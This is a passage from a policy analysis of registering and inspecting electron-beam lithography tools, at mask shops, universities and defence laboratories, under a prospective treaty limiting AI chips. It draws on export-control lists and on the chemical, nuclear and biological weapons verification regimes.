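None of these entries includes a throughput criterion. A research system with a 5-nanometre beam at 2 nanoamperes easily qualifies, although it would take nearly seven months to expose half of a 300 mm wafer once at 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre. MAPPER's FLX-1200 could expose a wafer in about an hour, but its reported overlay error of about 25 nanometres is only just inside the limit. A similar machine with an error of 28 nanometres and a beam wider than 15 nanometres would meet neither criterion, so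 the entry would not cover it even though it is much faster than the research system.

Precision is a better test for export controls than for a treaty on AI chips. A government may want to keep a good research system out of a rival's military laboratory even if it would make only a few devices there. A treaty body trying to limit the number of AI chips has more reason to care about a tool's beam current and the area it can pattern in a day. It could use the tests in 3B001 to identify precise machines, but it would need another measure to find productive ones.

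A much broader US entry, 3B991, covers electron-beam systems designed or modified for mask making or chip processing. A shaped beam or electrostatic deflection is enough to qualify. The entry applies only for anti-terrorism reasons, so in practice most sales don't need a licence under it. It also excludes general-purpose scanning electron microscopes. A university could therefore import a microscope, correctly described as one in the export papers, and turn it into an electron-beam writer by adding a pattern generator.

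The US rules single out one group of microscopes in entry 3B903, which covers those designed to image chips, including to recover a chip's design. A microscope must meet seven conditions to be covered, including a stage accurate to better than 30 nanometres and a voltage above 21,000 volts. The entry shows that regulators can separate a specialised microscope from an ordinary one, but its conditions concern imaging and do not test whether the machine can also write.

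### How the lists of other countries compare

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses, and its members work from a common list. According to a Wassenaar Arrangement statement, it has 42 member states, including the United States, Japan, Germany, Austria and the Netherlands, but not China. The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) implements the Wassenaar controls, and Japan writes them into its own regulations under different numbers. The criteria for electron-beam tools should therefore be much the same on all these lists, and an AI treaty could adopt definitions that most toolmakers already use.

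The lists differ more in what each government has added. University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that the EU included items that EU governments supported but the export-control groups couldn't unanimously agree on. Mondaq's *European Commission revises dual use list* says that the update brought the EU closer to the United States, which already had many of the same controls. The EU usually updates its list every year, according to AEB's *Check your material master*.

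If a treaty copied today's thresholds, its registry could stop matching national lists within a few years. If the treaty referred to those lists instead, a government could change which tools belonged in the registry by changing its own export rules. The drafters would need their own definition of the tools covered, with an agreed way to revise it.

The controls also apply to different destinations. The US entry requires a licence for mask writers and direct-write tools going to countries in a particular column of its country chart, which omits many allies. For advanced scanners, it uses a shorter list, made up of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The scanner rule also covers transfers within those places, so a Chinese company that passed a US-controlled scanner to another Chinese company could need a US licence. That comes closer to tracking a tool after its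 sale than anything in the rule for mask writers.

### Why a licence is not a registry entry

A licence lets an exporter send a tool to a particular buyer, usually for a stated use. The government's file shows who applied, what the tool was and where it was meant to go, but a registry entry has to show where the tool is now, who owns it and whether it still works.

Many tools never get an export licence. NuFlare can sell a mask writer to a Japanese mask shop, and Zhejiang University can sell Xizhi to a laboratory in Beijing, without exporting anything. Sales within the EU are another large gap. AEB notes that listed items always need authorisation to leave the EU, but most can move freely between member states. If IMS sent the Dresden writer from Austria, no export licence would record the shipment.

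Where an export licence exists, its record of who holds the tool goes out of date. Suppose a mask shop imported a shaped-beam writer under licence in 2010 and sold it in 2020 to a dealer, who resold it to a start-up in another province. The exporter's government may still have only the original buyer's name. Governments can attach conditions on resale, and officials sometimes visit buyers to check, but they don't visit every machine every year.

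A registry would need the maker to report each machine's serial number and first delivery, and each owner to report a move, a sale, a long shutdown or the scrapping of the machine. Owners would also have to report major modifications, because a technician could fit a wafer stage to a mask writer without moving it, and inspectors would care more about that than about a new address.

A registry should track the scrapping of tools as closely as their sale. Tekscend Photomask says it is replacing end-of-life mask tools in Europe, and other shops will have to replace theirs as they age. An old mask writer might go to a scrapyard, a parts dealer or a smaller shop that can repair it. If the registry deleted its entry, it would lose track of a machine that could still draw masks.

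Makers can help track the tools they still service. The chip that switches the beams in a multi-beam writer wears out after a few years, and few companies could supply another. Entry 3B001 also covers components and accessories specially designed for the listed tools, so a shipment of spare parts can require a new licence and give officials a more recent address. Quartr's *JEOL Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026) lists tighter export controls as one of the main reasons for JEOL's loss in the spring quarter.

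National governments keep licence files for their own purposes, and the files contain customers' names and commercial details. Japan might be willing to give a treaty body the location of every mask writer its companies have exported, but it would probably be less willing to show China the applications it had refused. The simplest start would be for makers to list serial numbers and last known addresses, which owners could then correct.

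## What would registration ask of mask shops?

Under the lightest form of registration, a mask shop would check the toolmaker's record of the shop's mask writers and report any later move or sale. A treaty could also let inspectors visit to confirm that the writers are there, or require the shop to report how it uses them. Mask shops would probably accept the paperwork with little objection. They would have far stronger reasons to resist reporting on use, the only one of these obligations that could alert inspectors to a new AI chip.

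### Location, presence and use

Declaring a mask writer's location reveals little, because mask makers tend to advertise their newest machines. Tekscend Photomask named the exact model, an IMS MBMW-100 Flex, when it announced the installation in Dresden. Photronics (2025) announced that it had installed a multi-beam writer at its plant in Boise, Idaho. Chipmakers' captive shops have no outside customers to advertise to and may be more reluctant, but governments have agreed to far more sensitive disclosures. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

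Inspectors visiting a mask shop could confirm that the declared machine exists, that the owner hasn't sold it or replaced it with an older one, and that nobody has fitted a wafer stage. But they would not learn which masks the shop had written between visits.

Reports on use could show more, because mask work follows new designs. What inspectors would learn depends on how much detail the reports contain.

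| What the shop reports | What inspectors could learn | What the shop gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Hours written | How busy the writers are | Little beyond its own workload |
| Masks finished, divided into EUV and DUV | How much advanced work it does | Its capacity and product mix |
| Full mask sets, with the process generation | That somebody is preparing a new advanced chip | The timing of customers' products |
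| The customer and purpose of each set | Whether the customer calls it an AI chip | Customers' product plans |
| The layouts | Possibly what the chip does | The designs themselves |

Inspectors could learn almost nothing about a chip's design from a mask writer's hours of use alone. A multi-beam writer takes about ten hours to write any mask, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Next-Gen Mask Writer Race Begins*, so a set of masks for a new AI processor would take as long as a set of the same size for any other chip.

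A count of completed sets would be more useful, but a set could be for a phone processor. Inspectors would want to know at least the process generation and the die size to pick out a likely AI chip. They could also miss a set that a chipmaker had split between its own mask shop and an outside supplier. To prevent that, the customer would have to report the whole set, or the treaty body would have to combine several shops' records.

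### The secrets in a mask shop

A full set of masks carries a customer's entire circuit layout. Photronics writes in *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to US regulators, that customers provide their designs "on a confidential basis". The company had about 636 customers that year, many of which compete with one another. An inspector who could browse its files would see more chip designers' work than any customer could.

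The job records are sensitive even without the layouts. A large order can reveal a product before its designer announces it, and repeated orders for the same layer may show that an early version had a fault. The mask maker Compugraphics gives customers a secure portal for following each order from placement to delivery, according to MacDermid Alpha's *It all starts with the photomask*. Each customer presumably sees only its own orders, but an inspector with the shop's full job log would see everyone's.

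Totals can reveal information too. Photronics' five largest customers supply half its revenue, and the biggest supplies 16 percent. If the number of advanced masks at one plant suddenly doubled, a competitor who saw the report might well guess whose chip they were for. Even in its report to shareholders, the company identifies its three biggest customers only as A, B and C.

Mask makers have legal and commercial reasons to guard this information. Photronics uses non-disclosure agreements with employees, customers and vendors, and warns that a data breach could lead to lawsuits or damage its reputation. It describes securing customers' data as an important part of its risk management in its 10-K cybersecurity statement, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *PHOTRONICS INC 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2025). Tekscend Photomask publishes certificates under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard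 for information security. The certificate for its Taiwanese subsidiary covers data preparation, customer service and the server room, the places where an inspector would find job records.

Some shops also make masks for defence chips. Photronics has contracts with the US government and has said the Boise writer supports "U.S. Government Trusted" masks as well as commercial ones. The US Defense Department accredits trusted chip suppliers through its microelectronics agency, DMEA, which publishes a list of them. But the government would be unlikely to want foreign inspectors to learn which military chips a shop was making masks for.

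Harack and colleagues call the general problem a transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness needed to prove compliance may leave a state less secure. The problem would be worse if the treaty body collected every shop's job records in one database, because a spy who broke into it would have the product plans of much of the world's chip industry. It would be safer to leave the detailed records at the shops and send only totals to the treaty body.

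### How managed access works

Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention raise a similar conflict. Inspectors need to establish that a chemical plant isn't making weapons, while the owner wants to keep the plant's processes confidential. The treaty therefore provides for managed access, in which the two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see and the owner shields the rest.

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* describes how a site can protect sensitive information during a challenge inspection, which one member state can request at a suspect site in another. Site staff first brief the inspectors and point out anything the staff consider sensitive. The inspectors then propose a plan, starting with the least intrusive methods that could settle the question. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can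 let inspectors choose a few buildings at random instead of opening all of them, and it can limit a chemical test to checking whether particular substances are present.

If the host restricts access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The host may take measures to protect national security but may not use them to conceal a violation. Inspectors may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

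No country had requested a challenge inspection by 2016, when the UK government described the system to British companies in *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The practical evidence therefore comes from routine inspections of declared plants, where companies can use the same protections. Inspectors don't operate the site's equipment, the company reviews their draft report, and officials check that the inspectors' hard drives have been erased before the team leaves. British law also makes unauthorised disclosure of what inspectors learn a crime. The UK receives about ten inspections a year, and most end with no unresolved issues.

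These results are encouraging, but the UK government also tells companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use would make inspectors suspicious. That advice would be hard to follow in a mask shop, where nearly every job is confidential. The Convention's facility agreements are a better model for mask shops because they settle the limits of access in advance. Inspectors can then work freely within those limits without wondering why a particular screen is covered.

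### What inspectors would see at a mask shop

An agreement for a mask shop could keep the data-preparation room closed, since inspectors don't need to enter it to confirm that a writer is present. In the cleanroom, staff would cover customers' names on mask boxes and any screens that show layouts, job queues or magnified images of masks. Inspectors would check the serial numbers on the writer's frame and a few major parts, such as the stage, against the maker's list.

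If the treaty also required use reports, an employee could display the mask writer's hour counter with the rest of the screen hidden. The shop would disclose its total writing hours and how many plates it had finished and scrapped, with separate figures for EUV and DUV. Customers' names, pattern files and the dates of individual jobs would stay private.

For shaped-beam writers, the shop should report total hours, not hours per job, because the time for each job would reveal roughly how complex the customer's layers were. *Next-Gen Mask Writer Race Begins* gives typical averages of 2.5 to 13 hours per mask in 2017, but 14 to 60 hours for the most complicated masks.

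The reporting period also matters, because monthly totals might let a rival work out when a customer had finished a design. Annual totals would hide the date better, but a secret programme could have its masks for most of a year before the inspectors saw any sign of them.

The Convention allows tests on chemicals to be limited to a yes or no answer, but that would be much harder with a mask layout. A chemist can test a sample for a listed substance, but one layer of wiring doesn't show what a processor is for. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre, checked by rival states, that can run computations on secret data without revealing it. A similar facility might one day compare mask layouts with an agreed description of AI chips. Somebody would first have to write that description in terms of shapes on a mask, and inspectors would need to know that the file they tested was the one the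 shop had used to write the mask.

### What a visit would cost

An inspector could enter the cleanroom and read the mask writer's serial number without stopping the machine. Mask shops control temperature, humidity and dust closely, so inspectors would have to wear protective clothing and keep to an agreed route.

Stopping it would cost more. Multi-beam mask writers have no reliable public price. MarketPublishers' *Global Electron Beam Lithography Equipment and Mask Writers Market Growth 2026-2032* gives an average of about $7.1 million, but that average includes research systems and other cheaper tools. Another market-research firm, QYResearch, puts sales of multi-beam writers at $647 million in 2022 and IMS's share at 74 percent, or about $480 million. If IMS and JEOL delivered eight to 20 machines that year, the range estimated earlier, each cost between $24 million and $60 million.

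The cost of an hour's writing is then

*c* = *P* / (*L* × 8,760 × *u*)

where *P* is the price, *L* is the machine's working life in years and *u* is the share of the year it spends writing. A $40 million writer that lasts seven years and writes for 80 percent of the time costs about $815 an hour. The price range alone would move this from about $490 to $1,220. The working life and the 80 percent are assumptions, as are the stoppages in the table.

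| What inspectors ask for | Writing hours lost | Cost of machine time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the serial number while the machine runs | 0 | $0 |
| Stop between masks to check parts behind a cover | 4 | $3,300 |
| Stop near the end of a mask, which ruins the plate | 16 | $13,000 |
| Open the vacuum chamber and recalibrate afterwards | 72 | $59,000 |

For an ordinary visit, staff time would probably cost more than machine time. A routine chemical inspection usually has two to four inspectors, and the British government sends about three escorts. If four mask shop employees each spent two eight-hour days on a visit, their time would cost $6,400 at $100 an hour.

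Sales figures give a rough upper limit on the cost of a stoppage. Photronics sold $225 million of chip and display masks in the first quarter of its 2026 financial year, an average of about $9,300 an hour for each of its 11 plants. A plant that stopped completely for 24 hours would delay about $224,000 of sales, most of which it could recover later. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund Grant To Tekscend Photomask* puts Tekscend's expansion of a single Texas mask shop at $223 million, which is about a thousand times the delayed sales.

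These sums may understate how much delays would annoy customers. Photronics sometimes has to deliver the first masks of a set within 24 hours of receiving the design data, so even a short stoppage could make it miss a deadline. Damage to a machine would be worse, because some mask-writing and inspection machines take a year or more to arrive. Inspectors should therefore have to show a specific reason before asking a shop to open a writer.

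Advance notice of a visit would reduce the disruption. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the lowest-risk plants it covers at least 120 hours' notice, which would be enough for a mask shop to plan its work around the visit. Most owners could not bring in and set up a missing writer in that time, but they could alter records.

Reporting on use would take no time away from writing masks. The main burdens would be the software, the checking and the confidentiality risk, so a treaty designed only to minimise lost production could end up with the obligation that mask shops dislike most.

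### Could a shop falsify its use reports?

Inspectors would need more than a mask shop's own figures, because a shop willing to make secret masks would presumably also be willing to file a false report. They could check the report against records kept by the shop's blank suppliers, the outside companies that repair its machines and the customers that receive its masks.

Chemical inspectors already make this kind of comparison. In a mass balance, they check whether the chemicals a plant bought and produced match what it used, sold, stored and threw away. The equivalent for a mask shop would be

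blanks in stock at the start + blanks bought = masks delivered + plates scrapped + test plates + blanks in stock at the end

Plates are easier to account for than chemicals, because inspectors can count them and don't have to allow for material lost in pipes or waste water. Photronics gets its blanks mainly from Japanese and South Korean suppliers. Inspectors could compare the shops' reports with sales figures from companies such as AGC, which the eBeam Initiative (2025) describes as a leading provider of mask substrates.

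The balance would work only if inspectors also checked the scrapped plates. If the ten-writer shop in the earlier example recorded its 80 secret masks as failures, bringing the year's failures to about 730, the totals would still balance. But inspectors who chose 20 of those failures at random and asked to see the plates would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If they chose 20 from all 7,200 plates instead, their chance would be about 20 percent.

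The shop would have to keep its rejects until the next visit for this to work. Each plate would also need a permanent number, so that the shop couldn't present an old reject in place of a missing one. Inspectors could read the numbers without a microscope, so they wouldn't see the circuit patterns, which are far too fine for the naked eye.

Service records provide a separate check on the hours. If a multi-beam writer needs about ten hours per mask and its maker's engineers record 7,000 hours of writing, the shop should have exposed about 700 plates. A report of 600 would leave 1,000 hours to explain, perhaps by tests or unusually slow resist. This comparison is much less precise for shaped-beam writers, which could write 17 very complicated masks or 400 simple ones in 1,000 hours.

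Customers' declarations would help least against a determined programme. An honest customer could confirm how many masks it had received, which would expose a shop that had invented an order to explain its missing blanks. But a secret programme wouldn't declare its own order, and a company working with it could say the masks were for an innocent product.

Missing records should count against the shop too. Chemical inspectors can record an "uncertainty" when a plant withholds records or has too few to complete the balance. These findings are very rare, but the UK government says they suggest to every other member that the country isn't complying. A mask treaty would need a similar rule, or a shop could avoid every comparison by keeping poor records.

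These comparisons make it much harder to hide regular secret work and, if scrapped plates are available, could expose even a single set. But they work only if at least some of the records come from organisations the cheating government doesn't control. A country that made its own blanks, serviced its own writers and owned the customers could make all the figures agree. Inspectors could at least ask a Japanese company for service records on the JEOL writers in Chinese mask shops, but that check would weaken if the shops switched to Chinese machines.

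## What would registration ask of universities and national laboratories?

For most universities, registering a research electron-beam system would take a few hours of paperwork a year. Visits by inspectors would take more staff time, and rules about who may use the tools could interfere with research and teaching. Weapons laboratories are a separate problem, because an inspector may walk past secret work unrelated to chips on the way to the tool.

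Even a light burden needs a reason, since one research system could draw only about 20 modern AI dies a year.

### What researchers use the tools for

A research system suits any experiment that needs a few very fine patterns. In photonics, which guides light around a chip, researchers draw channels and gratings with edges smooth enough not to scatter the light. Quantum physicists draw superconducting circuits and the small electrodes that hold single electrons in place. X-ray microscopes often focus their beams with zone plates, discs of concentric rings. The outermost rings may be only a few tens of nanometres wide, and their width limits the detail the microscope can show. Groups that work on compound semiconductors draw the narrow gates of fast radio transistors and the gratings that set a laser's wavelength.

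Some research with electron-beam systems has little to do with electronics. NNCI (2026), the annual report of a network of shared laboratories at American universities, describes a University of Kentucky group that used an electron beam to make fluorescent patterns of tunable colour in polystyrene. The network's 16 sites had 15,263 users in the year to September 2025, who spent about 1.2 million hours on tools of all kinds. The network doesn't count electron-beam hours separately.

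Cornell University runs one of the larger sites. Cornell NanoScale Facility's *Cornell NanoScale Science & Technology Facility* (2024) lists two electron-beam systems, a JEOL 9500 and a JEOL 6300, in a laboratory open to American and international users. For the latest year, NNCI gives two counts of Cornell's users, 1,119 and 1,150, and reports nearly 70,000 hours of use across all the tools. About an eighth of the users work on electronics, fewer than work in the life sciences.

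The University of Waterloo in Canada has a smaller facility that specialises in quantum research. *Annual update* (Fitzpatrick, 2025) reports 265 users and 48,784 hours of equipment use in the year to April 2025. The facility's JEOL electron-beam writer ranked fifth among its tools by hours used and first by revenue. Companies supplied 16 percent of the users and 49 percent of the equipment revenue, partly because they pay three times the academic rate. A treaty that exempted academic research would therefore have to specify what happens when a company rents time on the same machine.

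Students also learn on these tools. Cornell's facility trained 408 new users in the year, and Waterloo logged 961 hours of equipment training. The University of Colorado's shared facility ran an electron-beam workshop in 2024 and started a user meeting to introduce its new system, according to COSINC (2025). A registry that listed operators as well as machines would need constant updating, because a large share of the operators are new every year.

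### The paperwork for one shared facility

Cornell's first declaration would cover two machines. For each, the staff would give the maker, model, serial number, owner and room, and perhaps the maximum beam current and the largest wafer the stage can hold. JEOL should already have most of this in its delivery records, so the staff would mainly be checking it.

The form would need clear definitions. Cornell's recent purchases include a scanning electron microscope, which could draw patterns if someone added a pattern generator, and an "E-beam Evap" machine, which uses electrons to evaporate metal and can't draw patterns. An official who searched university equipment lists for "e-beam" would find many such evaporators.

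The facility would also have to report later moves, sales and major upgrades, but not routine repairs. Equipment can also change hands within a university. Waterloo's facility took over six pieces of equipment from another research group at the university during the year. None was an electron-beam writer, but a similar transfer of a writer would need a report only if the registry named the responsible group rather than just the university.

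The registry would also need a rule for long breakdowns. One of Waterloo's plasma etchers was out of service for nearly the whole year with an electrical fault that neither the staff nor the maker's engineers could fix. If an electron-beam writer broke down for that long, inspectors would want to know whether it was still in the building, but the university shouldn't have to file a new form every time a repair failed.

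The United States already collects similar forms for two other treaties, which gives some idea of the time involved. Reports under the nuclear Additional Protocol take 549 American organisations a total of 920 hours, or about 1.7 hours each, according to *Additional Protocol to the U.S.*, a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which collects the reports. A single response takes between 23 minutes and 6 hours. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Federal Register (2025) gives 15,815 hours for 725 respondents, or about 22 hours each. These official estimates cover mines, factories and traders as well as universities.

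A registry of machines should be closer to the nuclear forms, because nobody has to add up a year's production. The table uses the nuclear range for the declarations, and its other figures are round-number assumptions.

| What Cornell would do | Assumption | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| First declaration | 6 hours for each of two systems | 12 |
| Yearly form saying nothing has changed | Shortest nuclear response | 0.4 |
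| Report of a move or upgrade | 2 hours each time | 2 |
| Visit to read two serial numbers | Two staff for half a day, plus 8 hours to prepare | 16 |
| Yearly list of users and purposes | 150 electron-beam users at 15 minutes each | 38 |
| Visit to examine a year's projects | Four staff for two days, plus 40 hours to prepare | 104 |

At $100 an hour, the first declaration would cost $1,200. Cornell's facility took in $3.7 million in user fees that year and has 19 technical staff, so it could easily manage the form. A professor who owns one old system and has no technician would find it harder. Staff changes can also cause mistakes. A Cornell specialist who supported electron-beam users retired in 2025 after 24 years, and in a small laboratory such a person might be the only one who remembered the registry. If a university's form is late, officials should send a reminder before suspecting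 cheating.

The list of users and purposes would take about 100 times as long to prepare as the yearly form. Facilities such as Waterloo's already log the time on each tool, so counting hours is easy. Describing projects is harder, and the descriptions would be less reliable because staff would mostly have to repeat what the users told them.

### Foreign users

A treaty could also restrict who uses a registered tool, for example by barring researchers from countries that haven't joined. The effect would depend heavily on how the drafters defined a foreign user. NNCI counted only 44 users from foreign institutions in the latest year, or 0.3 percent of the total. Cornell had about six. But these figures are based on employer or university, so a Chinese doctoral student enrolled at Cornell counts as a Cornell user. A rule based on nationality would affect many more people, including students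 whose degrees depend on the tools.

Export controls already require universities to consider nationality. American rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, although they generally exclude research intended for publication. A registry wouldn't need to add to these requirements, because inspectors can confirm where a machine is without knowing its users' nationalities.

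Screening visitors would also miss NNCI's remote users, who pay a site's staff to do the work and never have to enter the building. A foreign programme could send a design file and receive a finished sample by post. Inspectors would need the customer list to find such an order, and that list may be confidential. NNCI leaves 139 companies out of its published list because their contracts with a site require anonymity.

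### Objections to visits and to forms

Universities have much weaker grounds for refusing to fill in a yearly registration form than for refusing an inspection. They already publish the models and locations of their tools to attract users, so a form with the same information would expose nothing new. Many also let the public in. More than 60 people toured a new Waterloo laboratory at an open house in June 2024, and Cornell's facility gives tours at alumni reunions.

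A visit can cause problems if inspectors look beyond the machine. Unpublished results could reach a competing group, and inspectors might see a company's samples lying beside a student's. The visit would also take staff away from users, and inspectors who arrived during a long exposure might have to wait for it to finish. A visit with ordinary notice, limited to checking the serial number, avoids most of these problems.

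The nuclear regime treats declaring a site and admitting inspectors as separate obligations. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), on which countries base their Additional Protocols, bars the agency from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors may ask for access to a declared research site to resolve an inconsistency or a question about whether the declaration is correct and complete. They normally have to let the government explain first. If they still want to visit, they must give at least 24 hours' written notice and state their reasons. A government that can't provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means.

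A similar rule for electron-beam tools would leave most universities with only the yearly form to file, but a false form might go unchallenged for years. Inspectors could reduce this risk by comparing the forms with the toolmakers' delivery and service records. They would ask to visit only if the two disagreed.

National law would also affect any visit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement 0694-0135* says that inspectors' access in the United States under the Additional Protocol must respect the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, and that American law exempts the reports from public-records requests. Universities would probably want the same exemption for anything beyond a tool's address, since a rival could otherwise request a description of their projects.

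### Weapons and defence laboratories

Some national laboratories are as open as a university. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, takes part in the NNCI network through its partnership with Virginia Tech. But at a nuclear weapons laboratory, the electron-beam system may be in a classified building, next to experiments on detectors or weapon components, and the laboratory may not want a foreign visitor to see the corridor, the staff or the neighbouring rooms. Even the registration form could be sensitive, because a newly declared system might suggest that a secret project had begun.

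Managed access would help with some of these worries, but the United States has usually wanted more protection. The Bureau of Industry and Security's statement mentions a national security exclusion that lets the government keep sensitive places and activities out of its Additional Protocol. For chemical inspections, the Commerce Department escorts inspectors at company plants but not at Defense or Energy Department sites, according to *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*.

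The nuclear exclusion would be harder to justify in an AI treaty. The five states that the nuclear treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states may choose which parts of the Additional Protocol to accept. Because they may lawfully keep their weapons, an uninspected room in one of their laboratories undermines the treaty less than one in another state would. An AI treaty would mainly have to check the United States and China, and if either could exclude any site it liked, it would have an obvious place to hide a chip programme.

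Little would still be lost if the exclusion covered only research systems, because the location of one reveals so little about chipmaking. A defence ministry could declare how many systems each site had without naming the rooms. If inspectors doubted the count, the site could bring a system to an unclassified building when it was next due to be moved or replaced. The exclusion would be far more dangerous if it covered scanners or a fast direct-write tool, so the drafters would need to write it for particular machines, not for whole sites.

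Military funding would be a poor test of which laboratories to exclude, and a better one is whether the room is classified. The Microelectronics Commons, a US defence programme, paid for 16 of the 20 tools that Cornell lists as recent acquisitions, but the facility is open to companies and visiting students.

### The chemical exemption

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the clearest exemption for small laboratories. Its strictest rules apply to Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents and have few peaceful uses. A country may hold no more than 1 tonne of them in total for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

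According to the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes doesn't have to declare the work or accept routine inspections. The exemption doesn't cover protective work, such as testing gas masks against a nerve agent. Even an exempt laboratory may send these chemicals only to another member country, and both governments normally have to give 30 days' notice.

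Above 100 grams, the government must approve the facility and send a detailed technical description at least 180 days before a new facility starts work. The government must also report each year what the facility made and plans to make. Inspectors visit, and they may install monitoring instruments. According to the supporting statement for the chemical forms, no American company currently has a declared facility in this category.

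A registry could copy the principle by exempting tools that can pattern only a small area each year. But area would be harder to use as a limit than mass. A chemist who has made 90 grams of a nerve agent has at most 90 grams to divert, whereas the area an electron-beam tool can pattern depends on its settings, and the fastest settings draw features far too coarse for a modern chip. A threshold would therefore have to state the feature size and the dose as well as the area.

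With chemicals, the quantity is also a measure of the danger. The area of patterned silicon is a poorer measure, because a square centimetre may hold either an optical experiment or the test transistors for a secret fab. If inspectors are worried about what a programme learns from a research system, a limit on area will do little to help them.

### Nuclear research without nuclear material

The Additional Protocol is closer to this second concern, because it requires governments to declare some research even when it uses no uranium or plutonium. Governments must give the location and a general description of work they fund, authorise or control on subjects such as enrichment or reactors. For private research, they must make every reasonable effort to provide this information, but only for work on enrichment, reprocessing and the processing of certain wastes.

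The IAEA's Additional Protocol does not require governments to declare theoretical or basic scientific research, or research on medical and agricultural uses of radioactive materials. Governments update their declarations by 15 May each year or report that nothing has changed. In the United States, universities are among the organisations that file. They must give the location and a general description of their research, but not its results.

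A chip treaty could likewise ask for a short description of research on advanced chipmaking processes. But enrichment is a narrow speciality, while engineering departments around the world work on transistors and their materials. The exclusion for basic research would also be hard to apply. A student who draws an experimental transistor made from a new material may consider it basic physics, while a chipmaker may consider it process development. Universities would have to make that judgement for hundreds of projects, and a government that wanted to hide a project could describe it as basic research.

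The nuclear rules on equipment are easier to copy. Governments report exports of listed equipment every quarter, including where the buyer intends to use it, and the IAEA can ask the importing country to confirm the details. A similar rule for electron-beam tools would put most of the work on the makers and their governments. If Japan reported a JEOL sale to a laboratory abroad, that report could create the registry entry, and the laboratory would only have to confirm it. Tools sold within their home country would need a separate report.

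The equipment list also has a better model for a threshold than the chemical treaty's 100 grams. It excludes "zero energy" reactors, defined as those designed to produce no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. An explanatory note says the exclusion isn't meant for a reactor that someone could reasonably modify to produce significantly more. The test is therefore what the reactor could produce, so a low output in one year wouldn't be enough to exempt it. A similar test for electron-beam tools would take into account a wafer stage or a stronger source that the owner could easily add.

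Any such threshold would need regular revision. The IAEA's governing board can amend the equipment list in the Model Additional Protocol on expert advice, and changes take effect after four months. But nobody had used this procedure in the 25 years after the board approved the protocol, according to *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022), a study by the Vienna research centre VCDNP. A list of chipmaking tools would go out of date in much less than 25 years.

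National rules can take a long time too. The United States signed its Additional Protocol in 1998 and published the final reporting regulations in October 2008. A similar delay for a chip registry might give universities years to prepare, but the registry would be incomplete during that time.

### Why Washington refused biological inspections

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. Governments had been trying to add one since 1995 when the American delegation rejected the proposal, according to Whitehair and Brugger in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. The chief US negotiator, Donald Mahley, said in a speech published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that the United States rejected it because the inspections would put security and business secrets at risk without making it easier to catch cheats.

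Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant biological sites, and said that they changed too often for any list to stay accurate. Chemical plants were easier to list because the economics of production kept them few and their equipment made them recognisable. Research electron-beam systems fall between the two. The dedicated systems probably number no more than a few thousand and came from a few makers, so listing them is practical. A list of converted microscopes, like a list of biological sites, would not stay accurate for long.

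Mahley also objected that visits would mostly take place in countries unlikely to cheat, and that a company that used its right to cover equipment might attract suspicion. Both problems could arise with electron-beam tools, many of which are in open universities in the United States, Europe and Japan. But these are arguments against visits, and a list of addresses that the universities already publish would carry little of the risk he described, except at defence sites.

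He described a dilemma over defence research that would also apply to a tool registry. If countries could leave sites out, a cheat could work in the undeclared ones, but rules that covered everything would expose legitimate secrets. The United States considered neither result acceptable.

Confidentiality may not have been the only reason the proposal failed. Ward argues in *The BWC Protocol* (2004) that the talks would have stalled even without the American rejection, because some other governments wanted to weaken the Convention. Mahley also complained in his speech about countries that wanted to abolish export controls in return for accepting inspections. A chip treaty could face the same demand, since China would have good reason to ask for access to foreign tools in return for registering its own.

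### Have such rules held back academic work?

There is little public evidence of how a registry would affect research. The Hangzhou newspaper report about two Chinese institutions that couldn't buy electron-beam tools doesn't show how much research they lost. Refusing to sell a tool is also far more restrictive than asking its owner to report its location, so even a well-documented loss would be weak evidence of a registry's effect.

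The best sign that treaty declarations impose a low burden is that few people complain about them. The Commerce Department invited comments on its nuclear forms in 2023 and its chemical forms in 2025, and received none either time. The forms may be easy to complete, or the affected laboratories may not read official notices.

The chemical treaty was amended to make one small exception for laboratory work. Medical and diagnostic laboratories use tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on the Schedule 1 list, and governments may now report shipments of 5 milligrams or less at the time of transfer, without the usual 30-day wait. A 30-day wait can matter more to a laboratory than an hour of paperwork, and a chip registry could cause similar delays if universities needed permission before moving or repairing a tool.

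Usage figures would probably not reveal a small effect from registration. NNCI's sites had 1,442 academic users from outside institutions in the latest year, compared with 1,531 in the year before the pandemic. NNCI suggests that outside users found it harder to return after the pandemic and that cuts in federal funding may have kept some away. A yearly form would have little effect compared with either.

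The Commerce Department already has better figures on inspection costs, because any American facility that undergoes a chemical inspection must report its total costs to the department within 90 days. The department doesn't publish these reports. A chip treaty could require the same reports from universities and require that the totals be published without names, so that its members could see what an inspection costs a laboratory.

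## Which registration rule would catch the most for the least inspection?

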